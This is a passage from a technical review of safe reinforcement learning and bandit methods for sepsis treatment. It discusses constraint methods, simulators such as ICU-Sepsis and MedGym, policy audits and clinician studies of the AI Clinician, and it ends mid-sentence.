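A runtime filter compares each proposed dose with the patient's current measurements and blocks any dose that breaks a rule. Yan and colleagues contrast their method with such filters, known as shields, which correct unsafe actions as they arise. A filter can stop every dose that a hospital has prohibited if the measurements are correct. If a sensor shows a normal blood pressure when the true value is 50, the filter may allow the wrong dose or block the right one.

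Enough rules together may exclude every dose, in which case a doctor should decide. A bandit study should also treat a policy and its filter as one candidate, because the survival rate with the filter does not show how patients would do under the same policy without it.

Checking only every four hours would miss a dangerous fall in pressure between two checks. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, therefore require

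$$P(\text{the patient is in the safe region at every moment of treatment})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Their method also chooses when to make the next check, and it sets stricter limits at each check so that the patient is likely to remain safe until the next one. For example, if blood pressure could fall by 8 mmHg before the next check, it must be at least 73 mmHg now to stay at or above 65 mmHg.

The same requirement could apply to lactate, but the limit would have to be chosen carefully. The woman with pneumonia arrived with a lactate of 4.1. If the safe region were everything below 2, she would start outside it, and no treatment could satisfy the rule. Requiring lactate to fall at a minimum rate would be more practical. But laboratories measure lactate only at intervals, so the program would have to predict the values in between. Lactate can also stay high because the liver clears it slowly, and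 a strict limit might then lead to more fluid or vasopressor than the patient needs.

### Limiting the chance of too much treatment

When a learner chooses among whole policies, a hospital can limit the chance that a patient's total exposure to treatment is too high. This is called a chance constraint, and a limit on average exposure can't replace it. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, show why by comparing two strategies, each with two steps. One treats half of the patients at both steps and the rest at neither. The other tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to treat each patient. Both give an average of one treatment per patient, but 50% of patients receive two treatments under the first strategy, compared with 25% under the second.

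Kim and Jang's rule considers a finite set of candidates. For each candidate $g$, it needs an estimate of the outcome, $\hat V(g)$, and the distribution of the total cost over a stay, $C(g)$. It selects

$$\arg\max_g\hat V(g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(C(g)>B)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the budget and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated probability of exceeding it. If no candidate qualifies, the rule makes no recommendation.

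The probability has to be estimated, so a candidate can pass by luck. Suppose there are $m$ candidates and $n$ independent observations of the total cost for each. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every candidate that passes has a true probability of exceeding the budget of at most

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof bounds the error in one candidate's estimated cost distribution, then adds up the chances of a larger error across all the candidates. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, $m$, because $m$ appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 patients per candidate and $\eta=0.05$, the margin is 5.0 percentage points for four candidates and 7.0 for 400. A sample of 1,000 patients per candidate is far more manageable than the 320,000 observations of one dose in one state that the method of Xu and colleagues needs. The rule needs fewer data because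 it estimates only one probability per candidate.

The margin is still too wide for rare harms. Narrowing it to one percentage point for four candidates would take about 25,000 patients per candidate. The formula also assumes the costs come from patients who followed the candidate policy. Kim and Jang designed the rule for old records, where a model usually has to predict the costs, and any error in the model adds to the margin.

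The researchers tested the rule on a sepsis simulator with 720 physiological states and eight treatment combinations. The 21 candidate policies ranged from aggressive to sparing. The researchers added random errors of 15% to the estimates and repeated the test ten times. The next table shows the results for a limit of 12 treatments per stay on average. Lost survival is relative to the best candidate within this limit, and the last column shows how often the rule chose a candidate that exceeded it.

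| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Lost survival (percentage points) | Average cost over budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42.0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 36.4 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 26.6 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 8.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 19.4% |
| 0.70 | −12.9 | 97.3% |
| 1.00 (no limit) | −15.1 | 99.2% |

The rule stayed within its tolerance of 0.20. On average, 12.6% of simulated patients exceeded the treatment limit under the policies it chose, compared with 42.7% under a rule that checked only the average number of treatments. But survival was nearly 42 percentage points lower than with no limit, because treatment helps patients in this simulator and the limit withholds care that many of them need.

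The result depends on what the budget counts. In this test, every treatment counted against the budget, whether or not it harmed the patient. A hospital would do better to count something closer to harm, such as hours on a very high norepinephrine dose or litres of fluid beyond a stated surplus. If the budget is too small, the sickest patients, who tend to need the most treatment, could still be denied it. The hospital sets both $B$ and $\varepsilon$, and a doctor can understand a tolerance of 10% without knowing the statistics behind it.

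The average error in the cost estimates does not reliably show how often the rule will choose a candidate that is over budget. In the sepsis simulator, the rule did so in 0.7% of cases when the model underestimated costs by 30%, and in 33% of cases when it underestimated them by half. A second test combined simulated outcomes with real measurements from 3,000 intensive care patients with sepsis. One model in that test underestimated costs by only 5.3% on average, yet the rule chose a candidate over budget in 12% to 15% of cases. The model's error ranged from −28% to +79% across candidates, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average. A hospital would therefore need to check the cost estimates for each candidate separately.

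A chance constraint also ignores the size of an excess. Suppose the budget is 10 litres of fluid and the tolerance is 20%. Under one policy, 10% of patients receive 10.5 litres, and under a second, 10% receive 16 litres. All other patients receive 6 litres. Both policies pass, although the excess is 12 times larger under the second. When harm grows with the excess, Kim and Jang suggest requiring the average among the most heavily treated 20% of patients to stay within the budget. That average is 8.25 litres under the first policy, which passes, and 11 litres under the second, which fails.

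### Comparing outcomes with standard care

A patient can stay within every treatment budget and still do worse than she would have done under standard care. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, set a limit on that difference. Bayesian optimization is a way of searching for the best option with few trials, using a statistical model to decide what to try next. In their version, the new treatment is safe for a patient if

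$$Y_{\text{new}}-Y_{\text{standard}}\ge-\omega,$$

where $Y$ is an outcome such as the reduction in blood pressure in a trial of a new drug, and $\omega$ is the tolerated shortfall.

Nobody can observe $Y_{\text{standard}}$ for a patient who receives the new treatment. Avery and colleagues therefore train a model to predict it on part of the records from standard care and measure the model's errors on the rest. They use these errors to calculate an upper bound that the true outcome should exceed in only, say, 1% of patients. If the new treatment's outcome is more than $\omega$ below this bound, the algorithm counts a violation. It becomes more cautious when violations are too frequent, and it can always return to standard care, which satisfies the limit by definition.

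The user also sets $\alpha$, the share of patients for whom the limit may be violated. Part of that share has to cover errors in the upper bound. If $\alpha$ is 5% and the bound fails for 1% of patients, the algorithm's target violation rate is (0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 4%.

This is a sensible use of old records, because the model only has to predict the results of care that doctors gave, not those of an untested policy. The new patients must resemble the recorded ones, or the researchers must correct for the differences. Avery and colleagues give the example of using records from one hospital for a study at another with older patients. Researchers can give more weight to the older patients in the records, but the guarantee weakens if the weights are wrong.

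The method suits outcomes measured on a continuous scale better than survival. If 80% of patients survive under standard care, the model usually can't rule out survival for a particular patient under that care, so the upper bound is survival. Every death under the new treatment then counts as a violation, unless $\omega$ is so large that the limit has no effect, while deaths under standard care don't count. With a 4% target for violations, a new policy with the same 80% survival could be used on only about one patient in five, and a slightly better policy on only a few more. The algorithm would restrict a good treatment because it compares individual outcomes that are mostly a matter of chance.

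Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of chemical reactions, on film ratings and on artificial data, and violations stayed below the permitted rate. A larger $\omega$ led to fewer returns to standard care and better results on the main objective. None of the tests involved patients, and the researchers stress that controlling the violation rate is not enough for medical use. The rate gives equal weight to a slightly smaller fall in blood pressure and a catastrophic one, and it allows some patients to be harmed before the algorithm becomes more cautious.

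### Weighing benefit against side effects

Another approach gives safety a weight in the choice of treatment instead of a fixed limit. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, do this with Thompson sampling, a bandit method that draws a plausible value for each arm from the data so far and favours the arm with the highest draw. They use separate models for benefit and safety, and they take the patient's characteristics into account. For each arm the combined score is

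$$w\times\text{benefit}+(1-w)\times\text{safety},$$

where the researchers choose $w$ before the trial.

Kanrar and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials, each with 200 participants, that compared a placebo with three doses of a drug. The high dose had the greatest benefit but was the least safe, and the medium dose was best overall when benefit and safety counted equally. A version of their method that considered only benefit assigned many participants to the high dose and did worse on safety than equal randomisation. The version that considered both did best on safety but gave up some benefit. They also applied it to data from a trial of a treatment for alopecia, a disease that causes hair loss.

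The weight $w$ expresses a value judgement. If a sepsis trial gives survival a weight of 0.9 and avoiding amputation a weight of 0.1, the learner would accept up to nine additional amputations for each additional survivor. Patients might disagree about whether that exchange is acceptable, so they and their doctors should help to choose the weight. If the weight is wrong, the learner will keep favouring the wrong treatment however much data it collects.

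A weight also can't exclude a dangerous arm, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. The published algorithm guarantees every arm a minimum share of participants to make the final comparison reliable. With the 10% minimum that Kanrar and colleagues recommend, at least 100 of 1,000 patients would have to receive candidate C from the earlier example. Its survival rate is 70%, compared with 80% under standard care, so about ten more deaths would be expected among those 100 patients. The algorithm can stop the trial early when the evidence on benefit is clear, but it has no stopping rule for harm. A sepsis trial would need to add one and allow an arm's share to fall to zero.

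## What simulations show about harmful actions

The published tests of both algorithms for protecting individual patients used simulators. A simulator can estimate how the same patient would have fared on a different dose, which no hospital can observe, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the underlying model.

### 50,000 simulated patients with sepsis

Xu and colleagues simulated a hospital using the 750-state model that Komorowski's team had estimated from MIMIC-III for the AI Clinician. Each stay involved up to 20 decisions. The learning algorithms had no access to the model. Each began with 500 randomly generated past stays and then treated 50,000 new simulated patients.

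The researchers tried exploration budgets between 0.078 and 0.119, ran each at least four times, and averaged the results. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, these budgets allow each patient's chance of survival to fall by about 8 to 12 percentage points. The comparison included UCBVI, which has no safety limit, and CUCBVI, which limits only the total loss.

The new algorithm's regret levelled off at a similar rate to that of UCBVI and CUCBVI. It met the per-patient constraint "most of the time" at every budget, while the other two broke it significantly more often. CUCBVI's violations are unsurprising because it was not designed to meet this constraint. The paper graphs the violations but gives no counts in the text.

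"Most of the time" is also weaker than the safety theorem, under which there is a high probability of no violations at all. One possible reason is that some doses in the simulator use more than half the budget, which the theorem assumes never happens. Another is that the experiment used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires. With 50,000 patients, each pair of state and dose has an average of about 53 observations. The published bonus would then be about 1,600, although the return cannot exceed 20. With a bonus that large, the algorithm would still be choosing whichever dose it had tried least, and its regret would not level off. The researchers mention no change to the bonus, but the results are hard to explain without one. If the margins were narrower, the theorem does not cover the version the researchers tested.

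With a larger budget, the new algorithm's regret came closer to that of UCBVI and CUCBVI, which implies that theirs was lower. The new algorithm therefore seems to have caused more expected deaths in total than UCBVI and CUCBVI, even though it had the fewest violations. Some people might accept that in exchange for spreading the risk more evenly, but spreading risk is a different benefit from reducing harm.

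### What a violation counts

A violation occurs when a patient's doses lower her *expected* outcome, relative to a learned baseline, by more than the budget. This definition does not support Xu and colleagues' statement that each violation means a patient has received "a failed treatment or experienced an adverse outcome". If the doses lower a patient's chance of survival from 90% to 78%, she has a violation at a budget of ten points but will probably live. Another patient, who receives the baseline throughout and has a 60% chance of survival, may die without a violation.

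The count also doesn't measure how much each patient loses. The table shows three invented groups with a budget of ten points, assuming no later gains offset the losses.

| Patients | Survival lost by each, in percentage points | Violations | Expected extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 6 |

The group with no violations has the most extra deaths. An algorithm could eliminate its violations by moving patients from the second group to the first, where each is slightly better off, but it could also do so by spreading smaller losses over many more patients.

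The baseline used to count violations is also a problem. The 500 past stays contain at most 10,000 decisions for 18,750 pairs of state and dose, so the first baseline rests on an average of less than one observation per pair. If following it gives a patient a 65% chance of survival where doctors would achieve 80%, the 15-point loss is not counted as a violation. The definition also compares each algorithm with a baseline learned from its own data. An algorithm that learns quickly soon has a better baseline, so the same dose can count as a violation for it but not for a slower one.

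A hospital could not count violations, because the definition uses the true value of every dose, including those the patient did not receive. It could only add up estimated losses. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the override reduces large modelled departures from a learned baseline. To support the claim that the method avoids harm, the researchers would need to count deaths, or defined injuries such as prolonged low blood pressure, and compare the counts with those under the clinicians' policy in the same simulator.

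### HIV treatment over 1,000 days

Xu and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks on a simulator of HIV treatment. The simulator describes a patient by six cell and virus concentrations. Every five days the program chooses whether to give each of two classes of drug, for a total of 200 decisions. The reward depends on the patient's immune cells, free virus level and side effects. Because the concentrations vary continuously, a patient almost never returns to exactly the same state. The program therefore resumes exploring when it reaches a state close enough to its target. The safety and regret theorems do not cover this version.

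Each program started with 10,000 random samples and treated 1,000 simulated patients. The new algorithm had significantly fewer violations than standard Q-learning, which explores by sometimes choosing a drug at random. The table gives each program's highest return, in millions.

| Method | Highest return |
|---|---|
| New algorithm, budget 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| New algorithm, budget 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
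| New algorithm, budget 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The paper concludes that careful exploration improves on conservative Q-learning, which gives low estimates to treatments with little data. But with a budget of 60, the new algorithm did slightly worse than conservative Q-learning. The paper does not specify whether the margins in its table are standard errors or standard deviations. If they are standard errors, the largest difference, between budgets 40 and 60, is only 1.2 times its standard error, so none of the differences exceeds the noise. If they are standard deviations over nine runs, some differences exceed the noise, but the smallest budget does best and the middle one worst, which the theory does not predict. The new algorithm does not clearly beat ordinary Q-learning under either reading.

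The highest return over 1,000 patients is also the wrong measure of safety, because it shows only how well the luckiest or best-treated patient did. It would be the same even if the program had badly harmed the first hundred patients. An average over all patients, or the results of the worst-treated tenth, would be more useful.

Conservative Q-learning is the baseline in this experiment, so it has no violations "under our definition", as Xu and colleagues put it, and would have none even if it treated every patient badly.

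### StepMix in small random models

Li and colleagues tested StepMix on artificial models with five states, five actions and three decisions. They chose the transition probabilities at random, along with a reward between 0 and 1 for each action. In ten trials at each setting, StepMix and its variant EpsMix both reached the best policy without breaking the limit on expected return. BPI-UCBVI, an algorithm with no safety constraint, also reached the best policy but broke the limit in early episodes. A stricter limit delayed learning, and a better baseline improved results throughout.

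In a second test, the program had to learn its baseline from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes, with a threshold of 2.2 out of a possible 3. The results changed little. A third test, on a model with four states and two actions, compared the two algorithms with DOPE and OptPess-LP, which also limit the expected loss in each episode. All four stayed within the limit. DOPE started exploring first but had much higher regret than StepMix, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

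These violations are easier to interpret than those of Xu and colleagues, because the threshold stays the same regardless of the learner's data. The tests also show that a method can be perfectly safe and learn nothing, as OptPess-LP did. But they provide little evidence about patients. The first model has 25 state-action pairs at each decision, so 5,000 recorded episodes supply an average of 200 observations of each pair. A sepsis model with 750 states and 25 actions would need 3.75 million recorded stays to match that.

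In the artificial models, the learner can also recover easily from poor actions. The models have no state like death that an episode cannot leave, and the next random transition after a poor action may return the learner to a good position. The baseline chooses actions with probabilities based on their true long-term values, so it seldom makes a serious mistake. Doctors do not know those values, and a baseline estimated from their records can have kinds of error that the simulated baseline cannot.

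### ICU-Sepsis, where random doses do no harm

ICU-Sepsis, a simulator by Choudhary and colleagues, gives researchers a common test bed that doesn't require access to patient records. It has 716 states, including those for death and survival, and the usual 25 dose combinations. The reward is 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise, so the average return is the survival rate. The standard version allows a dose in a state only if it was used there more than 20 times in the records. The table also includes a variant that requires more than 5 uses, as in the AI Clinician.

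| Policy | Survival in ICU-Sepsis | Survival in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | 78% | 74% |
| Estimated clinicians' policy | 78% | 77% |
| Best possible policy | 88% | 96% |

In the records behind both versions, 77% of patients survived. Choudhary and colleagues call the variant's 96% survival rate unreasonably high. They suspect that the program exploits rare doses that happened to precede good outcomes, and when they removed doses at random, results varied more in the variant than in ICU-Sepsis. The simulator in Xu and colleagues' experiment came from the AI Clinician. If it has the same weakness, their algorithms partly learned to exploit chance patterns in the data.

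Random doses do as well as doctors in the ICU-Sepsis simulator because it replaces doses that doctors rarely gave with common ones. This can hide a serious mistake. If a program orders no vasopressor for a patient in deep shock, which doctors almost never did, the simulated patient receives an ordinary treatment instead, and the results don't show the mistake.

A safety test based on survival then has almost nothing to detect. Random dosing easily passes a threshold of 74%, which is four points below the clinicians' policy. Suppose one learner doses 5,000 of 50,000 patients at random before it finds the best policy, and another doses only 500 at random. Average survival would be 87.0% for the first and 87.9% for the second, and neither would be expected to cause any extra deaths compared with the clinicians' policy. If random dosing of real patients gave 50% survival, the first learner would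 have caused 1,400 extra deaths during its random phase and the second 140.

In the variant, random dosing does only three points worse than the clinicians' policy. In a simulator of this kind, the sepsis experiment's budgets of 8 to 12 points would therefore permit more loss than random dosing causes on average.

The narrow range is a reasonable choice for comparing how fast algorithms learn, which is the purpose of ICU-Sepsis. Choudhary and colleagues did not want an algorithm to look good merely because it had learned to avoid absurd doses. They warn against using the simulator to draw conclusions about treatment and note that a policy that does well in it might change vasopressor doses abruptly.

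### MedGym and harm between decisions

ICU-Sepsis moves in four-hour steps and does not record harm within a step. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulators in which the patient's condition changes continuously. They combined simple equations for physiology with a neural network and fitted a separate model to each of 770 MIMIC-III patients. The program controls oxygen, vasopressors and fluids, and it can act at fixed times or choose when to act next.

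MedGym scores treatment and safety separately. The treatment score approximates SOFA, so lower is better. Safety is the share of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L. The table shows how an algorithm that penalises unsafe conditions during training performed on 70 test patients.

| Data used to train the policy | Timing | Average organ failure score | Time with lactate below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many patients | fixed | 7.96 | 89.2% |
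| Many patients | chosen by program | 7.45 | 89.4% |
| Similar patients | fixed | 7.23 | 91.5% |
| Similar patients | chosen by program | 7.16 | 88.4% |
| The same patient | fixed | 6.41 | 97.5% |
| The same patient | chosen by program | 6.20 | 96.0% |

Letting the program choose the timing lowered the organ failure score in all three cases but reduced the time within the safety limit in two. The changes are small and each policy comes from a single training run, so the ranking may not hold. Even so, a lower average organ failure score does not guarantee more time within the safety limit. The policies trained on the same patient are unrealistic because they require fitting a model to the course of her illness before treatment begins.

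The averages for safe time also do not show that a group of patients did very badly. For the first policy in the table, safe time averages 89%, with a standard deviation across patients of 29 percentage points. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 31 points, which would occur if some patients were safe all the time and the rest never. The results must have been close to that pattern, with roughly one patient in ten above the lactate limit for most of the simulation.

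MedGym can expose harm that ICU-Sepsis misses, but the six measurements in its sepsis version do not include blood pressure, so that version cannot check whether a policy leaves very low pressure untreated, one of the hazards in the AI Clinician's safety review. A second version, built from synthetic records of acute hypotension, tracks blood pressure and measures the share of time it stays at or above 65 mmHg. Wang and colleagues note that a close match with recorded patients does not show that the simulator responds correctly to other treatments. They also note that MedGym is not a validated digital twin, a computer copy of a patient accurate enough to predict her response. They have not yet used it to test a method designed for safe exploration in continuous time.

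### Exact answers about a simulated policy

Average survival does not show how a policy treats patients before the final outcome. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, examined this with model checking, which calculates the exact probability of an event in a model instead of estimating it from simulated patients. COOL-MC is a tool that applies model checking to learned policies.

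Gross first calculated the range of survival rates possible in ICU-Sepsis, from 63.3% under the worst policy to 87.5% under the best. The worst policy is about 15 percentage points below the clinicians' policy, even though the simulator allows only common doses. Some sequences of common doses are therefore harmful in the model, but a program that chooses at random rarely follows them for long. Under every policy, at least 44% of patients reach a state in the top quarter for organ failure, and at least 20% reach one with both severe organ failure and high lactate.

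Gross then trained a neural network to copy the best policy and refined it with a shield that replaced any suboptimal dose during training. The refined network matched the best possible survival. About 54% of patients received the highest fluid level without a vasopressor at some point, and 10% received the highest levels of both together.

The total fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the network mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Another explanation is that the network uses the previous dose to tell apart the only 700 or so fixed sets of measurements it receives. Either behavior could fail with real patients, whose measurements are not limited to those 700 combinations, and neither can be detected from the survival figure. Previous doses can still be a reasonable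 input. Jia and colleagues, for example, added the last vasopressor dose to make dose changes smoother.

Exact calculation removes sampling error but not errors in the model. The shield, for example, defines a safe dose as one that is optimal in ICU-Sepsis. Model checking would be more useful for specific hazards. Gross suggests calculating how often a policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, but does not report the result. A hospital could calculate this for every candidate policy before a bandit study, provided it checked the doses the policy ordered, not the ones the simulator substituted.

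### An audit for copied withdrawals

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented in November 2026, Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao tested whether two programs had learned to copy the withdrawal of vasopressors from dying patients. They changed measurements in test patients' records and observed how the programs changed their doses.

The first program, MedDT, imitates doctors and takes the patient's earlier doses as input. The second, HCT-RL, does not take those doses as input, and its training includes conservative Q-learning. MedDT did better on the usual measures. Its error in predicting the doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value under fitted Q evaluation was 65.3, compared with 63.4.

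HCT-RL did better than MedDT in the audit, reversing the earlier ranking. When the researchers raised only lactate, MedDT reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels, then partly reversed that reduction at the highest levels. HCT-RL increased treatment steadily, by about 10% in all. In a second test, the researchers lowered blood pressure, either alone or while also raising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose faster when all three worsened, while MedDT's response was hardly different. On newer records from MIMIC-IV, MedDT gave less vasopressor to the sicker patients. In a third test, the researchers added random errors to creatinine, a kidney measurement, and MedDT's doses changed 2.8 times as much as HCT-RL's.

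This is good evidence that a program can score well and still respond to worsening shock in the wrong direction. Passing the audit is much weaker evidence of safety. The lactate test combines fluid and vasopressor into one measure of treatment, so a program could pass by giving more fluid to a patient who is already overloaded. The test also checks only the direction of the change, and HCT-RL's 10% increase might be far too small or more than some patients need. A real patient's other measurements would rarely stay the same while lactate rose.

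The result also does not show that conservative training keeps a program from copying harmful actions in the records. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of doses that are rare in the records, but stopping vasopressors in dying patients is common, so the method does little to discourage it. HCT-RL also differs from MedDT in other ways. Besides hiding earlier doses, its training gives less weight to common choices and, in the part that imitates doctors, counts errors 21 times as heavily when the patient was receiving treatment. This heavier weighting alone could discourage the program from copying withdrawals. To isolate the effect of conservative Q-learning, researchers would have to train two versions of HCT-RL that differ only in that component and run the audit on both.

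## Evidence from clinicians and from trials with patients

In a hospital, a doctor can follow, change or ignore a learned policy's recommendation, so a study that uses the policy on patients also tests how doctors react to it. A simulation doesn't test this, because the simulated patient receives whatever dose the policy selects.

### The AI Clinician in London hospitals

Imperial College London has registered two studies of the AI Clinician, XP1 (NCT05287477) and XP2 (NCT05748301). The registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* describes XP1 as a test in "shadow mode", in which researchers showed batches of pseudonymised patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors. This let them connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety in current British patients. The doctors were not treating these patients, so their opinion of the advice could not change anyone's care. Such a study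 can identify recommendations that doctors consider dangerous, but it can't show whether following the software's advice would improve patients' outcomes.

In XP2 the program runs in real time on bedside computers in three intensive care units at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. The planned enrolment is 64, counting both doctors and patients. Patients must be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, eligible for full treatment and likely to survive more than a day. These criteria exclude most dying patients, whose records mislead programs that learn from them because vasopressors were withdrawn. They also exclude some of the patients for whom a wrong dose matters most.

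XP2 tests whether the system is workable, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The registry classifies it as observational, and the entry does not specify whether doctors may act on the advice. An undated copy of the entry lists the study as "not yet enrolling". The study is too small to measure survival. Even if all 64 participants were patients, each with an 80% chance of survival, the observed survival rate would have a standard deviation of five percentage points.

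### What consultants considered acceptable

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* reports a pre-trial evaluation from 2020. Three intensive care consultants looked at ten patients from MIMIC-III and entered the fluid and vasopressor doses they would give and how uncertain they were. The researchers then checked whether each consultant's range included the doses in the patient's record, those of the AI Clinician, and those of a newer model that takes the patient's whole history into account.

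| Source of the dose | Fluid: within a consultant's range | Fluid: outside all three ranges | Vasopressor: within a consultant's range | Vasopressor: outside all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | 58% | 13% | 70% | 3% |
| AI Clinician | 62% | 10% | 47% | 23% |
| Newer model | 64% | 3% | 64% | 3% |

The AI Clinician's fluid doses were about as acceptable as those in the record, but all three consultants would have rejected almost a quarter of its vasopressor doses. That is seven doses if there were 30 decision points, as the percentages suggest. The sample is tiny, and the consultants may have been wrong. Still, the AI Clinician also departs most from ordinary practice in its vasopressor doses, and clinicians in a bedside study would probably resist those first.

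### Ignoring, negotiating and trusting

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied how 24 intensive care clinicians use AI treatment advice. They retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and picked four past patients for whom its recommendation differed from what most doctors had done. Each clinician decided on the first patient without advice. For the other three, they saw a recommendation, first as plain text, then with a chart of the measurements behind it, and finally with a ranking of five alternative treatments. They chose only whether to raise, lower or keep each drug's dose the same, and thought aloud as they worked.

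Clinicians made the same choice as the program for both drugs in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. They rated the program as more useful when it explained its advice with a chart of measurements than with text alone, but neither kind of explanation changed how often they agreed with it.

The recordings show why the average changed so little. Seven clinicians ignored the advice every time. Twelve considered its parts separately, for example accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or postponing one of the two. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, and two always accepted at least part of it. In all, the advice had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions, partly changed 15, and fully changed 12.

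Some of the resistance came from how the model was built. Its third fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several clinicians would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours and preferred to give fluid and reassess her after one or two. Eleven wanted to examine the patient first, for instance by raising her legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. The model does not receive the results of these tests, so a doctor who overrules it after an ultrasound scan may be correcting an error.

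Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which doctors disagreed with the program, so agreement in routine use might be higher. But doctors already agree with the program in the easy cases, and a policy can improve on ordinary care only where it recommends something different.

### When the assigned policy is not the treatment

Suppose a bandit assigns the woman with pneumonia to the policy that gives 250 mL of fluid at hour four and raises norepinephrine to 0.25. Her doctor agrees about the fluid but leaves the norepinephrine at 0.10. She gets little of either, a combination that neither policy in the earlier example would have chosen. If she dies, the bandit records a death under the assigned policy.

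At 42% agreement, the earlier calculation implies that only about one patient in 190,000 would receive the assigned policy in full over a 14-step stay. Advice can also lead doctors to choose a treatment that neither the program nor senior doctors favoured. In Sivaraman's study, agreement with the usual choice of senior doctors fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it, though the differences were not statistically significant. Only 6 of the 36 decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice matched the program's, but a bandit would have attributed all 36 outcomes to the program.

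Counting only the patients whose doctors followed the advice would bring back confounding, and the bias can be large. In the next table, 1,000 hypothetical patients are assigned to a candidate policy that is exactly as good as standard care, and doctors override it mostly for the severely ill.

| Group | Survival under either policy | Advice followed | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mildly ill | 90% | 400 patients, 360 survive | 100 patients, 90 survive |
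| 500 severely ill | 60% | 100 patients, 60 survive | 400 patients, 240 survive |
| All | 75% | 84% survive | 66% survive |

Among patients whose doctors followed the advice, survival is nine percentage points higher than under standard care, even though the candidate policy has no effect. A learner that used this figure would raise the policy's lower confidence bound and apply the policy to more patients.

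Counting everyone under the assigned policy gives the correct 75%. But this measures the effect of *offering* the advice, which can be much smaller than the effect of following it. In Sivaraman's study, offering advice made decisions match the program nine percentage points more often. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, a policy that would improve survival by two percentage points when followed improves it by 0.18 points when offered. A trial would then need about 740,000 patients per arm, rather than the 6,000 calculated earlier.

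Statisticians can estimate the effect of following the advice by dividing the difference in survival by the difference in how often patients received the recommended treatment. The second difference here is 0.09, so dividing by it multiplies the margin of error by 11. The method also assumes that advice affects patients only through the recommended treatment, which is doubtful if seeing the advice makes a doctor examine the patient more closely or choose a third option.

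Doctors' trust can also change during the study. If they follow a candidate policy more often after a few good results, the survival rate of patients assigned to it changes too, but standard bandit guarantees assume that this rate stays fixed. A hospital should therefore record the assigned policy, each recommendation and each dose given, and measure how often doctors follow the advice before it lets a learning algorithm assign policies. A pilot study called CASPER makes a similar check for vasopressin. According to MedPath's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, software in the hospital's record system randomises patients to early or standard use of the drug. The study mainly tests whether the two groups actually start the drug at different times.

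### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

Doctors add vasopressin when norepinephrine is not enough, but the norepinephrine dose at which they should start it is uncertain. Researchers have learned a rule for this timing from records and have also compared early with late use in a randomised trial, so the timing of vasopressin is a useful test of learned advice.

For the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on 3,608 patients already receiving norepinephrine at five Californian hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the program decided whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. The researchers then applied the learned rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other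 American hospitals. The table gives medians at the start of vasopressin, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 (0.17–0.69) | 0.20 (0.08–0.45) |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 (1–14) | 4 (1–8) |
| Organ failure score (SOFA) | 9 (6–12) | 7 (5–10) |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 (1.8–6.8) | 2.5 (1.7–4.9) |

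The main change under the rule is that almost three times as many patients would get vasopressin. The rule is usually described as starting the drug earlier, but the median start time differs by only one hour. Practice in the training hospitals may have shaped the rule. Doctors there started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.14, compared with 0.6 in the Pennsylvania hospitals that supplied most of the test patients.

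In hours when doctors' actions matched the rule, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule in the combined test data. But in the 628 Californian patients held back from training, the interval for the difference ran from −48 to 129, so that estimate was almost uninformative.

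Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their result for confounding more thoroughly than most studies of this kind. They calculated an E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and death to explain the result away. For an outcome as common as death is here, the usual approximation is

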